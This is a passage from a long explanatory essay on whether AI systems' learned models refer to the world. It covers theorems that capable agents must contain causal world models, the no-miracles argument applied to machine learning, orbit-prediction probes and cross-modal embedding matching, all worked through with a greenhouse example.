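However, an instrument can do the checking instead of a person. Suppose a language model learns from the gardener's diaries, written while she ran the heater only when the lamp was on. The greenhouse is hot in 90% of the entries that mention the heater. Someone asks the model how often the greenhouse would be hot if the heater stayed on whether or not the lamp was on. If training rewards only predictions of the diary, 90% is a good answer. If a relay holds the heater on and a thermometer determines the reward, the best answer is 82%. A state that training kept because it helped the model reach 82% would get its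 function from the greenhouse itself, even though the model had learned the word "heater" from the gardener.

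## Proofs that capable agents must contain a model of their environment (2024–2026)

A system that learned to answer 82% might have memorised that answer. Memorising the right response to everything that could happen in a greenhouse would be much harder, and researchers have long suspected that a system that copes with enough changes must model what causes what. People often interpret a theorem Conant and Ashby published in 1970 to mean that any good controller of a system must have a model of it, but they proved something weaker, which even a controller that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy.

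Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove something closer to the popular reading. Their theorem is about agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. If an agent makes nearly the best possible decision after any of a large set of changes to its environment, we can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from its decisions alone, and the model is more accurate when the decisions are better.

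### Coping with changes

The theorem has four main conditions:

- The changes are interventions that alter a variable without depending on any other variable, such as holding the heater on. They include mixtures, where a lottery decides which of two interventions happens.
- The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practise afterwards. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a particular treatment, and who can't experiment on them.
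- The agent's decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that matters to its score. A forecaster meets this condition, but a controller that runs the heater doesn't.
- No single decision is best in every situation.

Suppose an agent earns one point for correctly guessing whether a greenhouse is hot, without seeing any of the variables. If somebody holds the heater on, the greenhouse is hot with probability 0.82, so "hot" is the better guess. Now suppose a lottery holds the heater on with probability q and otherwise runs an air conditioner powerful enough to keep the greenhouse cool. The greenhouse is then hot with probability 0.82q, so the best guess changes from "not hot" to "hot" when 0.82q passes 0.5, at q ≈ 0.61. An observer who sees the agent switch there can divide 0.5 by 0.61 to recover the 0.82.

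The agent guesses only about temperature, but we can also work out from its guesses how often the heater is on. With the lamp held off, the same method shows that the probability of a high temperature is 0.7 when the heater is held on, 0.1 when it is held off, and 0.28 when it is left alone. If the heater is normally on for a fraction h of the time, then 0.7h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.28, so h is 0.3. Repeating the calculation with the lamp held on also gives 0.3, which shows that the lamp doesn't affect the heater. The full proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the score to their causes, and then to the causes of those causes.

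Real agents make mistakes. Let δ be the agent's regret, the most by which its average score can fall short of the best possible one after any of the changes. Then the recovered probabilities P′ satisfy

|P′(v given its direct causes) − P(v given its direct causes)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable v that affects the score. The error limit γ is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the guessing game, an agent with a regret of 0.05 might switch anywhere between q = 0.58 and q = 0.64, because the two guesses are almost equally good there. The observer's estimate would then lie between 0.78 and 0.86. Halving the regret narrows the range to between 0.80 and 0.84.

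These errors can hide weak causes. If the lamp changed the probability of high temperature by only 0.01, the observer couldn't distinguish its effect from the agent's mistakes and would leave that arrow out, but the procedure never adds a false arrow. Richens and Everitt tried it on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables. It recovered the causal structure much more accurately than guessing would, even from agents with fairly high regret.

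The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as one where a variable affects how much the temperature fluctuates but not its average, and only the average matters to the decision. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can use it to find nearly optimal decisions after the environment changes, for any score that depends on the model's variables.

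### Pursuing many goals

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover a controller that runs the heater, because the controller affects its environment, though Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem could be extended. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that affect their environment by varying the goals instead of the environment.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, and it never changes. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, and in the next step turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

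The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability, so here δ is a failure rate relative to the best possible agent. An observer can then use its choices to calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof gives a procedure for finding P̂. We can apply it to the greenhouse using three states: "ready", "hot" and "not hot". Each trial starts in "ready". The controller then runs the heater for an hour, and the result is "hot" with probability 0.82. The lamp comes on in 60% of the trials, as usual, but isn't part of the state.

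Offer the controller two ways to succeed. It can press button A and then get at most r hot readings in 20 trials, or press button B and then get more than r. It must choose the button first, and has to run the heater in every trial. The probabilities of success are:

| r | A: at most r hot readings | B: more than r hot readings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.285 | 0.715 | B |
| 16 | 0.497 | 0.503 | B |
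| 17 | 0.725 | 0.275 | A |

A perfect controller therefore switches from B to A between r = 16 and r = 17. The observer takes the midpoint, 16.5, divides by 20 and gets 0.825. She needs only the first button press, so she never has to watch a trial. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the complete table of probabilities.

The two options are so close at r = 16 that a controller with a 5% failure rate could choose either. If it chose A, the estimate would be 15.5/20, or 0.775. Twenty trials make a goal of depth 41. At that depth, the formula limits the error to at most about 0.09 for a perfect controller and 0.12 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. With 2,000 trials, the limit for a perfect controller falls to about 0.009. Even an agent that usually fails must encode accurate probabilities if its failure rate stays below 100% for long enough goals.

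Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents first learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities, over ten agents for each amount of experience:

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
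| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The procedure worked well even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The errors barely fall beyond depth 50, probably because longer goals can't reveal more than the agent has learned. However, the researchers had built each agent to learn an explicit model and plan with it, then hid this model from the recovery procedure. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find an existing model, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without one would develop one.

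### What an agent can do without

An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need these probabilities. If its goal is a hot greenhouse an hour from now, it only has to know that the heater is more likely to work than the lamp. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.82 and 0.55 or 0.03 and 0.02. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals puts no limit on what the probabilities could be. Comparing "at most 16" with "more than 16", however, requires the agent to know how often the heater works, not just that it works better than the lamp.

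Agents with distant goals can also remain ignorant of some causes. Suppose the state includes both temperature and humidity, and running the heater for an hour has these results:

| | Dry | Damp |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Cool | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The heat may dry the air, or dry air may be easier to heat. Both explanations fit the table, and a controller that can't change the humidity separately can plan equally well without knowing which is right. But suppose someone installs a humidifier that keeps the air damp. The greenhouse will still be hot 80% of the time if heat dries the air, but only 50% of the time if dry air is easier to heat.

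An agent must know the arrow's direction to cope with the humidifier, which is why the 2024 theorem recovers it and the 2025 theorem doesn't. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals within the same environment. The table still contains some causal information, since it gives the effects of the agent's own actions.

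### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) shows that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by choosing at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. With a failure rate of 20%, for example, the greenhouse controller would have to choose B at least 67% of the time when r is 15, and A at least 68% of the time when r is 17. An observer who repeated the question could still see roughly where the controller switched from B to A.

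The limit of one half makes sense because a controller can stay within it without knowing how often the heater works. If it tossed a coin to choose between A and B, and then carried out the trials, it would succeed half the time whatever the heater's true probability was. Even the best possible agent can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate on these goals is never above one half.

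Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes another assumption by requiring the agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities then has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials, and the other is proportional to the agent's average regret.

Nayebi also considers agents that can't see the whole state. If the controller has only a thermometer, two greenhouses with different hidden workings might produce the same readings after every sequence of actions. We then couldn't work out which greenhouse the controller was in from any test of its choices. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to partly hidden environments, but Nayebi notes that the goals in that extension are still fully observed.

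An observer can sometimes recover the agent's predictions about its future observations. Nayebi's method is to let the agent choose between a bet on an observation and a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the bet is that the thermometer will show a high reading after an hour of heating, and the probability of this is 0.82. Offered ten lotteries with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect controller would prefer the bet to the first eight, which gives an estimate of 0.8. More lotteries would give a finer estimate. The lotteries are needed because a controller asked only to bet "yes" or "no" on a high reading would bet "yes" whether the probability was 0.82 or 0.55.

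Another theorem concerns memory. The thermometer might show 25 degrees twice, once just after the heater came on and once just after it went off. A controller that has to bet on the next reading will lose some of its bets unless its memory distinguishes the two cases, because the right bets are opposite. This theorem comes closest to showing that the controller needs something like z1, an internal state that differs according to what the heater has been doing.

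Even a perfectly recovered table generally can't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently, as Nayebi points out. The original greenhouse table has the same limitation.

### What "contains a model" means

Richens and colleagues count an agent as containing a world model if someone who knew all its choices could calculate the environment's probabilities from them. They say they have not shown that the agent uses this model, for example to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what it knows.

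An agent could meet their conditions with an enormous lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and every history. We could infer 0.825 from the table's entries for r = 16 and r = 17, but the number itself would not be stored anywhere in the agent's memory. The agent also would not need a variable such as z1 whose reference we could ask about. Li and colleagues excluded bare lookup tables from their definition of a world model for a similar reason.

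No real agent could store such a table. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so a capable agent almost certainly calculates its choices from something more compact. But that is an argument from economy, like the one about the 4,000 descriptions of the greenhouse. The theorems constrain only the agent's behavior, not the method that produces it.

The recovery procedures also assume that the observer already knows a lot. In the 2024 version, she knows what the environment's variables are and how they determine the score. In the 2025 version, she knows the states and actions, and can give the agent goals in those terms. When she concludes that the heater makes the greenhouse hot with probability 0.825, she gets the number from the agent's choices but supplies "heater" and "hot" herself. If she asked an identical agent at the pumping station the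 corresponding questions, she would get the same number and conclude that the pump makes the gauge read high.

Somebody has therefore already found the variables, which the methods in the light tunnel failed to do from raw pictures. Under the looser reading of "without human help", people may give the agent goals. But a goal such as "reach the state *hot*" also assumes that someone has divided the world into states, so the theorems can't show that an agent would find these divisions by itself.

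The observer's interpretation supplies only part of the model, because she can choose the words but not the number. If the heater worked only 40% of the time, a perfect controller would switch at a different r, however she labelled the states. The stone on the beach makes no comparable choices from which she could work out a number. The number is a fact about this greenhouse because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds there.

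Without that assumption, the link to the greenhouse becomes less clear. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent only has to act consistently with its own model, which may be wrong. Suppose the controller's model gives the heater a 0.6 chance of success. It would switch between r = 11 and r = 12, and the observer would calculate 0.575. These choices could come from a mistaken model of this heater or from an accurate model of another greenhouse with a weaker heater, and the procedure can't distinguish the two. To count the choices as a mistake about *this* heater, we need a reason to think the model is about this heater, and the variant doesn't provide one.

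### The controller and the printed table

If the observer printed the recovered table without its labels, the table would fit the pumping station and the greenhouse equally well, just as the controller's original model does. Nothing in the numbers would connect it to either one.

The controller has such a connection. When it runs the heater, a relay closes in this greenhouse, the air warms and the thermometer reading changes. If learning kept the controller's way of choosing because its choices led to hot or cool air here, the controller also has the history that teleosemantics requires. The printed table has neither of its own, although people could use it to describe the greenhouse.

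This connection comes from the wiring and the learning, and the theorems don't require either. In the 2025 experiment, the states were numbered items in a program, so the agents' models referred at most to states of the simulation, as in the simulated greenhouse. A model can therefore be accurate and recoverable without referring to anything outside the computer.

The theorems are more helpful to someone who already accepts an account like Shea's, on which a structural correspondence represents something if the system uses it and it explains the system's success. They show that an agent can't succeed at a wide enough range of goals unless its choices encode how the environment behaves, so the correspondence between its choices and the environment isn't accidental. Researchers would still have to look inside the agent, as they did with Othello-GPT, to learn whether particular internal states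 correspond to the environment and whether the agent's processing relies on them.

It is also unclear which link in the causal chain those states would refer to. When part of the environment is hidden, Nayebi's theorems require the agent to distinguish histories that lead to different future *observations*. A critic could say the controller only has to track thermometer readings, and that the heater matters only because it helps predict them. If the controller's goal is to keep plants alive, we have a better reason to say its states are about the heat itself, because a faulty thermometer that always showed 25 degrees wouldn't save them.

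The controller could carry out the procedure on itself, without a person. It could compute which button it would press for each r, find the switch between 16 and 17, and store the number 0.825. This would make explicit an estimate that had been implicit in its choices. But, as when it modelled its own sensors, the estimate would be about the heater only if its symbols already referred to the right things.

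## Whether predictive success shows that a model refers (2024–2026)

The controller's success might be a reason to think its symbols refer to the right things. If z1 had nothing to do with the heater, it would be strange for the controller to keep predicting the temperature correctly. Philosophers of science developed this kind of reasoning, which they call the no-miracles argument, to defend scientific theories.

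Putnam gave the best-known version in 1975. He was defending realism, the view that the theories of a mature science are usually close to the truth and that their terms usually refer, even to things nobody can see. He wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had already made a similar point, as Pizzochero (2025) recounts in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*. Smart argued that if there are no electrons, it takes countless lucky accidents for cloud chambers and galvanometers to behave as if there were.

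### Successful theories about nothing

In 1981, the philosopher Larry Laudan replied with a list of theories that were once successful even though their central terms referred to nothing. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in the ether, a substance that filled all of space. This theory implied that there would be a bright spot in the middle of a small disc's shadow, and experiments confirmed it, but there is no ether. Chemists had explained burning as the escape of phlogiston, which doesn't exist either. Laudan added that a theory can fail even though its terms refer, as atomic theory did in the eighteenth century. Bad predictions therefore wouldn't show that z1 fails to refer to the heater.

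Realists answer that many theories on Laudan's list came from immature sciences, and that a theory's success supports only the parts responsible for it. To predict the bright spot, physicists needed the claim that light waves add up in some places and cancel in others, but no claim about what the waves travelled through. Stathis Psillos defends this kind of selective realism, while John Worrall holds that structure is what survives from one theory to the next.

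Worrall's version is little help with reference, because Newman's objection applies to a theory that describes only structure. Psillos's version is more useful, but it requires us to find out which parts of a theory produce its successful predictions. For a neural network, this means altering an internal state and checking whether the predictions change, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT.

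Even the parts of a theory that produce its successful predictions can be wrong. In 1900, the physicist Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny balls and calculated the ratio of the metal's heat conductivity to its electrical conductivity. His answer was close to the measured values, but Pizzochero argues that this was a coincidence. The ratio depends on the electrons' heat capacity multiplied by the square of their speed. Drude's theory made the heat capacity about a hundred times too large and the squared speed about a hundred times too small, so the errors cancelled.

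A greenhouse controller could likewise predict the correct rise in temperature even if its model doubled both the heater's power and the volume of air. The errors would show only when something changed one quantity without the other. For example, if someone added a second heater and entered its true power, the controller would predict half the warming that the new heater produced.

However, Drude's word "electron" did refer to electrons, so his case is a problem only for the claim that success shows that a theory is roughly true. Laudan's cases are also a problem for the claim that success shows that a theory's terms refer.

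### The argument for learned models

The philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel adapted the no-miracles argument to AI in 2024. In *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel replace their earlier conclusion, that successful models contain accurate representations, with a weaker one about "quasi-representations". These are internal states that would count as representations if they were also *about* something.

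Let S mean that a model used in science is successful, Q that it quasi-represents what its task concerns, and F the proportion of models in the same field that succeed. The argument is:

1. P(S | Q and F) is high. A model that quasi-represents its target will probably succeed.
2. P(S | not Q and F) is low. A model that doesn't will probably fail.
3. Therefore, P(Q | S and F) is high. A successful model probably quasi-represents its target.

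Without F, this argument would commit the base-rate fallacy. Suppose that 100 models in 100,000 mirror their targets, and that a model succeeds 90% of the time if it mirrors its target and 5% of the time if it doesn't. About 90 of the models that mirror their targets will succeed, and so will about 4,995 of the others. A successful model then has less than a 2% chance of mirroring its target, although both premises are true.

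What is missing is the base rate, the proportion of all models that mirror their targets. We can't observe this directly, but we can estimate it from how many models succeed. If the base rate is b, then with the same invented percentages

F = 0.9b + 0.05(1 − b)

so b = (F − 0.05) / 0.85. The results depend heavily on F:

| Models that succeed (F) | Models that mirror their target (b) | Chance that a successful model mirrors its target |
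|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.2% | 18% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 53% |
| 39% | 40% | 92% |

The argument therefore works best in fields where success is common. But developers may not publish failed models, which would make F look higher than it is. A sceptic can also reject the 5% figure. If models that don't mirror their targets succeed 39% of the time, a field with a 39% success rate may contain no models that mirror their targets.

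Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel mainly claim that their argument is as strong as the traditional one, however strong that is. They apply it to GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts the weather, and say that even people who reject realism can accept it.

### What the argument leaves out

Quasi-representation is deliberately defined without aboutness, so the argument could be sound without showing that any state refers. The controllers in the greenhouse and the pumping station have identical memories and are equally successful. If we apply the argument to both, it supports concluding that each mirrors its own target. But we specify the targets when we describe the tasks, and the argument doesn't explain what makes one copy of z1 stand for a heater and the other for a pump.

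The memory chip that a power surge filled with a trained controller's values also predicts successfully. The chip was never trained, so a feature it shares with the trained controller must explain its success. If teleosemantics is right that only the trained controller's z1 refers to anything, that feature can't be reference.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a stronger claim in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which defends the attempt to explain what networks do by studying their internal workings. They count a pattern of activity as a representation if it has an appropriate correspondence with features of the input data "and hence the external world". Their reason is that data from the world inherit the world's regularities, and a network generalises to the extent that it learns them. They compare a network's internal variables to subatomic particles,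 which scientists have to posit and then discover. They accept that some networks only memorise answers or use faulty rules of thumb.

The "hence" is difficult to justify because good predictions of similar pictures are not enough to tell us which part of the world a state corresponds to. Some features of a picture of the greenhouse come from the heater, and others come from the lens. Both are part of the external world, but a state that corresponded to scratches on the lens would not be about heat.

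### Success that training selected for

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, show how this difficulty arises in medicine. They trained a network to detect whether small images of lymph node tissue contained breast cancer that had spread. All the training images came from one Dutch hospital, and pathologists had marked the tumours. They then tested the network on new slides from the same hospital, and on 34,904 images from another hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently.

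They measured the chance that the network would score a randomly chosen image with cancer higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The network achieved 0.98 at its own hospital and 0.94 at the other.

Philosophers distinguish prediction from accommodation. Scientists who build a theory to fit a fact have accommodated it, and many philosophers think this supports the theory less than a correct prediction would. In everyday speech, all of the network's correct answers about new images are predictions, but Pizzochero and Ratti count a correct answer as accommodation if training selected the network to give it.

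They don't count every answer about a new image as a prediction, although this seems to imply that they should. They think training selects for patterns, not for answers to individual images. An image from the first hospital contains patterns from its staining method and patterns of cancer. Training selected the network on both, so even its correct answers about new images from that hospital are accommodations. At the second hospital, the cancer patterns are familiar but the staining is not, so correct answers there are partly accommodation and partly prediction. A pure prediction would need an image with no familiar patterns, and a correct answer about it would be luck.

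To measure where an answer falls between these extremes, they calculated the average distance between the network's internal activity for each image and its activity for the most similar training images. They scaled the result so that 0 means identical to a training image and 1 means as different as possible. When they used the ten nearest training images, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for incorrect ones. The network was also less confident about unfamiliar images, even when it was right.

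They found something similar with ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They chose 300 proteins that had entered a database in 2026, about five years after the model's training data ended, and hid 15% of each sequence. The 5,583 gaps that the model filled in correctly had a median score of 0.17, and none scored above 0.43, so even its successes with newly catalogued proteins were fairly close to its training data.

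Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that the no-miracles argument for AI faces a dilemma. If success requires genuinely new predictions, hardly any model is successful, so the argument's first premise is false. If success includes correct answers about new data, most of it is accommodation, which is unsurprising because training selected the model for it.

This resembles an older reply to realists by Bas van Fraassen, who compared science to natural selection. He said we shouldn't be surprised that our theories succeed, because the unsuccessful ones didn't survive. Jarrett Leplin answered that this explains why we *have* successful theories but not what makes them successful. Similarly, training explains why the researchers have a network that works on slides from the first hospital. To explain why it also works at the second hospital, we have to say something about the network itself, presumably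 that it responds to patterns that cancer produces at both.

Pizzochero and Ratti agree that success under changed conditions should raise our confidence that a model has found the patterns that matter. A network that relied on the first hospital's staining could score 0.98 there but would probably do much worse elsewhere. They also say that quasi-representations are close to what they mean by patterns. Their objection therefore still allows success at the second hospital to count as evidence, though they deny that such success would otherwise be a miracle.

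Their distance score is also less damaging to realists than it looks, because it measures how similarly the network treats two images. If the network had learned to recognise cancer and ignore staining, it would treat images from the second hospital much like those it was trained on, and those images would have low scores. A low score might therefore mean either that the test was easy or that the network had learned what realists hope it has.

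The objection might also seem to imply that all of science is accommodation, since Einstein's theory of gravity relied on patterns already found in earlier observations. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that Einstein also relied on principles that didn't come from those observations, whereas a network gets nearly everything from its data.

Testing a model at another hospital shows only whether it depends on things that differ between the hospitals. Anything the hospitals share, such as the habits of the pathologists who marked the tumours, could still contribute to the 0.94. Likewise, if the gardener kept running the heater only when the lamp was on, nobody could tell from next year's records whether a model had confused their effects.

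### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits as ellipses but couldn't explain them. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that could predict orbits had also found the law behind them.

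The researchers simulated planets moving around a sun, recorded each body's coordinates at regular intervals, and trained a network to predict the next positions. The network became accurate even for solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at various points. If the network had already organised its knowledge around Newton's law, these examples should have been enough for it to work out the other forces.

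The forces it produced were badly wrong. The researchers searched for a formula that fit them and found a nonsensical one, nothing like Newton's, that changed depending on which solar systems they used. They concluded that the network had learned a collection of separate tricks.

This test is one example of a method they call an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network fills in what a small set of examples leaves open. In the simplest version, the researchers give every state of a world a random label, either 0 or 1. They train the network on a few labelled examples, ask it to label others, and repeat this with new random labels. They then calculate two numbers:

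- the probability that the network gives two inputs the *same* label when they lead to the same state
- the probability that it gives two inputs *different* labels when they lead to different states

Both numbers are needed, because a network that always answered 0 would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

Vafa and colleagues found that, in Othello, networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were in different places. This is consistent with the finding that Othello-GPT uses information about the discs, because a network could use the discs to work out the legal moves and then rely mostly on those moves when it learns something new. But the result shows that a network can contain and use a variable without applying it to new tasks.

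The orbit experiment looks like a counterexample to the second premise of the no-miracles argument, since the network succeeded without Newton's law, but that depends on what the network's target was. Training rewarded correct positions, and Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict those. The network might therefore quasi-represent the shapes of orbits and nothing about gravity. A defender could also say that the force test measured something the orbits don't reveal. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, but doubling the mass doubles the force, so a network can't learn the size of the force from orbits alone. It could still have learned how the pull weakens with distance, but the formulas showed no sign that it had.

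In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer a better defence. They blame the way the original network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones, so it had to learn which were close together. In the trained network, Liu and colleagues found that a weighted sum of its numbers for each interval accounted for about 86% of the variation in true position. The network had a rough map of space, but the points of a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. It couldn't calculate distances accurately, so it couldn't calculate a force that depends on them.

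In smaller experiments, more intervals required more data. According to a formula the researchers fitted, doubling the number of intervals takes about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map. They then gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up from one prediction to the next, so the researchers added noise to the training data to make the networks more robust.

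What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. Given many past positions, a network fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve. Given only the most recent ones, it developed internal states that represented forces.

Newton's laws suggest why. Suppose a planet's position along one axis was 10.0 and is now 10.8. With no force, it would be at 11.6 after the next step. If the sun's pull reduces this by 0.1, it will be at 11.5. A network given only the last two positions can't extrapolate the path's curve from them, so it has to compute the 0.1 from the planet's current position.

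This result shows that the original failure was not inevitable. But Liu and colleagues used an easier problem, with a single planet and a sun whose pull was the same in every example. Their result also makes accurate predictions weaker evidence that a network has learned any particular model, because networks can predict orbits well either by fitting curves or by calculating forces. To find out which method a network uses, researchers have to look inside it or test it on something new.

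The loose reading of "without human help" allows limiting the network's memory to a few positions, because the limit doesn't tell the network what any state stands for. But the researchers knew that Newton's laws require only a short history, and nobody would have had that hint if the laws had been unknown.

Even if the network has no state for force, its other states could still refer to things, just as Kepler's word "Mars" referred to Mars before anyone knew about gravity. But these planets were simulated, so the network's position states could refer at most to numbers inside a computer.

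### Does a better world model bring a system closer to meaning?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no improvement of this kind matters to meaning. He is writing about language models, which critics often say need world models or bodies. He thinks these critics are looking for meaning in the wrong place. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, he holds that to say something meaningful is to take on a commitment that others can challenge and hold the speaker responsible for. When a person talks with a language model, in his view, only the person does this. The person decides whether the model's output is correct, bears the responsibility for using it, and gives it whatever standing it has.

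Making a model more capable doesn't change this, since the model lacks a position in a social practice, not an ability. Fenoglio says that, for the same reason, no test of a model's behaviour could show that it has this position. He leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a position.

He seems right about responsibility. If a chatbot wrongly tells the gardener that the heater is on, and her tomatoes freeze, she may blame herself or the manufacturer, but holding the chatbot to its word would be pointless. A better model of greenhouses would make this mistake less likely, but it wouldn't make the chatbot more answerable for it.

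An internal state such as z1 may still refer. A rat's place cells stand for places, even though nobody holds the rat responsible for them. If reference required the ability to take on commitments, the internal states of rats, frogs and babies would refer to nothing. Fenoglio could limit his claim to language, but then it would no longer apply to the variables of a controller that produces no language.

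Fenoglio also treats correctness as something that people enforce. If the heating element fails at night and z1 stays at 1, the plants may freeze before anyone wakes up. According to teleosemantics, this is a mistake because z1 failed to perform its function, even if people may be needed to *call* it one. Fenoglio appeals to Wittgenstein's arguments about rules to deny that any fact about an isolated system could settle what counts as correct. But the controller isn't isolated in the relevant sense, because its function depends on its past interactions with the greenhouse.

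Steels's robots are a harder case for Fenoglio, because they correct each other's use of words without a human receiver. He could reply that the robots don't hold each other responsible for anything. He would then have to explain how the earliest human language users differed from the robots, without assuming that those people already had meaningful thoughts.

A richer world model can also affect what a state refers to. If the controller can detect when a lantern is causing a misleading camera reading, we have a better reason to say that its state z1 refers to the heater, although the controller is no more able to make promises than before.

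### What each kind of success rules out

Because a test can only expose errors that depend on what it changes, different successes support different claims about the controller:

| What the controller does successfully | Explanation this makes unlikely | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts new hours from the same records | It memorised the old hours | It relies on quirks of the camera |
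| Predicts as well with a different camera | It relies on quirks of the camera | It relies on the gardener's habits |
| Predicts what happens when a relay holds the heater on | It relies on the gardener's habits | Two errors in its model cancel |
| Predicts the effect of a second heater of known power | Those two errors cancel | It has learned a separate trick for each task |
| Learns a new task about heating from a few examples | It has learned a separate trick for each task | Its model would fit the pumping station equally well |

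Passing all these tests would be strong evidence that the controller has an accurate causal model and uses it widely, but it would not by itself show that the model is *about* this greenhouse.

According to teleosemantics, past success is more than evidence that a state refers, because it helps give the state its function. The accommodated successes that Pizzochero and Ratti consider unremarkable are therefore the ones that can give a state its reference. A prediction by the accidental memory chip, however impressive, does not make the chip's state refer. The tumour network succeeded by agreeing with pathologists' labels, so its reference to cancer would depend on people. A controller that learned from a thermometer would have succeeded by predicting how warm the greenhouse became.

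## Matching concepts to images by structure alone (2017–2026)

The pumping station fits the greenhouse controller's model only because its pump and valve happen to have the right probabilities. Such coincidences may be rare in practice. Researchers can test this by taking two representations that different systems learned separately and trying to match their items using only the relations within each, which is called blind matching. If this finds the right pairs, the correct pairing fits those relations better than the alternatives do.

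### Translation without a dictionary

Many programs represent each word as a point in space, called an embedding, and place words used in similar contexts near each other. In 2017, Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues tried to translate between two languages by comparing the shapes formed by each language's points, without a dictionary or any translated text.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe how researchers matched words across two languages. The researchers adjusted the points representing one language's words until a network could no longer reliably tell which language a point came from. They then used words that lay close together across the two languages as a provisional dictionary to improve the fit. They also corrected for "hub" words that were close to many others by chance. For English and Italian, and for English and Spanish,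 the translations were as good as or better than those from methods that started with known word pairs.

Mikel Artetxe and colleagues later did this for less similar languages, including English and Finnish. They first measured how similar each word was to the other words in its own language. Sorting each word's similarities from highest to lowest gives a profile of that word that requires no known translations.

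Some likeness between English and Finnish is unsurprising because their speakers write about much the same things, but it is less obvious that words should match pictures.

### Three words and three groups of pictures

Suppose a text program places "cat" and "dog" at a distance of 1, "cat" and "car" at 4, and "dog" and "car" at 5. A separate vision program has sorted its pictures into three groups, x, y and z. The distance between x and y is 4.8, between x and z 1.2, and between y and z 4.1. We can score any pairing by taking the difference between each word distance and the matching picture distance, squaring it, and adding the three results:

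| Cat | Dog | Car | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | x | y | 0.09 |
| x | z | y | 1.49 |
| z | y | x | 17.49 |
| x | y | z | 23.09 |
| y | z | x | 24.69 |
| y | x | z | 28.89 |

The best pairing makes z the cats, x the dogs and y the cars. Group y is easy to identify as the cars because it is far from both other groups. Telling the cats from the dogs depends on the smaller clue that "dog" is slightly further from "car" than "cat" is.

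If the text program had placed "cat" and "dog" at the same distance from "car", say 4.5, that clue would disappear. The top two pairings would both score 0.29, even though the picture distances still differ. The structure would leave two candidates, as it did when the heater and the lamp had equal effects.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. On this view, photographs and texts are like shadows of the same world, so the embeddings of vision and language models should become more alike as the models improve. They found that larger models did tend to have more similar embeddings.

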